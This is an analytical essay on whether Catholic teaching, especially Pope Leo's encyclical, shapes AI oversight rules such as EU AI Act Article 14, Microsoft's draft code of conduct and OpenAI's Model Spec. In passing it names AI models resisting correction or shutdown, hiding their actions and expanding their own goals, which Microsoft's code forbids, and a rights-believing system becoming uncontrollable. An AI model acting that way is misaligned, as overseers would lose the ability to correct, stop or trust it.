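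Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Older systems are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the act regulates too much, judged in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

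Companies have adopted versions of the norm for their own models. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September draft code of conduct forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, hide their actions or expand their own goals, and applies the same limits to any AI systems they direct. Microsoft plans to revise the code after a six-week consultation and use it in developing models from 2027. On 29 October OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

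Governments have also backed human control. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Britain's Andy Burnham asked all nations on 30 November to unite behind human control of AI.

These rules use similar words for different things. The company codes require that the company and those it authorizes be able to stop a model. Leo also wants independent oversight of the companies and a right to contest automated decisions. Companies have good commercial reasons to want models that obey them, but not to want inspectors. Agreement on human oversight in the narrow sense is therefore very weak evidence that Leo will get the rest.

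### Telling influence from agreement

Suppose a historian thinks, before reading a new AI law, that there is a 10 percent chance Catholic advisers shaped it. The law requires human oversight, a clause that would appear in 95 percent of laws Catholics had shaped and 90 percent of the others. The chance rises only to 10.5 percent (0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90)). Now suppose a weapons treaty calls for "self-aware" control, an odd phrase of Leo's that might appear in 5 percent of treaties Catholics had shaped and 0.1 percent of the others. The chance rises from 10 to about 85 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a rare phrase in a draft is stronger evidence of Catholic influence than principles that are already popular.

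Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI is a useful case for testing whether Catholic teaching influenced a company. The code has a Catholic-sounding title and came out less than four months after *Magnifica Humanitas*. Microsoft had signed the Rome Call, and one of its executives, Taylor Black, had praised the encyclical as useful to developers, according to Watkins (2026), in *Microsoft AI director*. But Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reported that the company had been working on the code for five to six months, so work began in March or April, before the encyclical came out. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had been writing about "humanist superintelligence" since November 2025. His reasons also differ from Leo's. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published two days after the code, Suleyman (2026) denied, as Leo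 does, that AI systems have feelings, but he stressed that a system trained to believe it has rights might be impossible to control.

The encyclical could still affect the final version. If a Catholic body used the consultation to ask for something that was missing in September, such as outside inspection, and nobody else asked for it, its adoption in the revised code would be fairly strong evidence of the encyclical's influence.

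Catholic and secular reasons also recommend different rules in some cases. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and rights. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility, which is a reason to keep a person in charge even when the person adds nothing to safety. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. If a system that screens benefit claims made fewer errors without its human reviewer, a regulator concerned only with errors might remove the reviewer. A regulator who followed *Antiqua et Nova* would have to keep a person responsible for each refusal. A law that did so and gave moral responsibility as the reason would be better evidence of religious influence than Article 14, though some secular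 philosophers argue the same way.

### What each view forecasts

| View | Forecast for about 2030 | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formation | Working organizations and model bills, but few laws | People from Catholic programs draft a bill or a technical standard | Task forces and grants produce only conferences |
| Ratification | Oversight rules spread equally in Catholic and other countries | Officials quote the pope after the text is settled | Drafts show a demand that entered from a Vatican text |
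| Access | Firm rules in Catholic hospitals and schools, little elsewhere | A government facing unrest over lost jobs brings bishops into policymaking | A leading AI company accepts inspectors because of a Catholic campaign |
| Filter | Catholics divide over AI by party | Conservative Catholics trust Leo less, and the gap on regulation widens | Catholics in both parties move the same way and stay there for a year |

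The formation view is the hardest to refute by 2030. Four years after *Rerum Novarum*, Germany's Christian miners had a new union, but Ryan had only just read the encyclical and no American state had a minimum wage. Supporters of this view should therefore look first for organizations, especially ones that employ engineers and lawyers.

The EU's timetable for Article 14 is one test of the pope's influence on politicians. If governments postpone the article again before December 2027, and Christian democrats vote for the delay, it will be hard to argue that a papal call for strong laws influenced Brussels. If the rules apply on time, that would best fit the ratification view, because Brussels wrote them years before Leo's call. A better test would be whether the EU adopts a change that the bishops wanted and most governments did not, such as ending the exemption from double checks in migration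 and asylum cases.

Polls could test the filter view sooner if someone surveyed people before and after a papal visit or a vote in Congress, and again a year later. No such comparison exists for the encyclical. The American presidential election of November 2028 may come before either event, and once the candidates have taken sides on AI, it will be much harder to separate the pope's effect from theirs.
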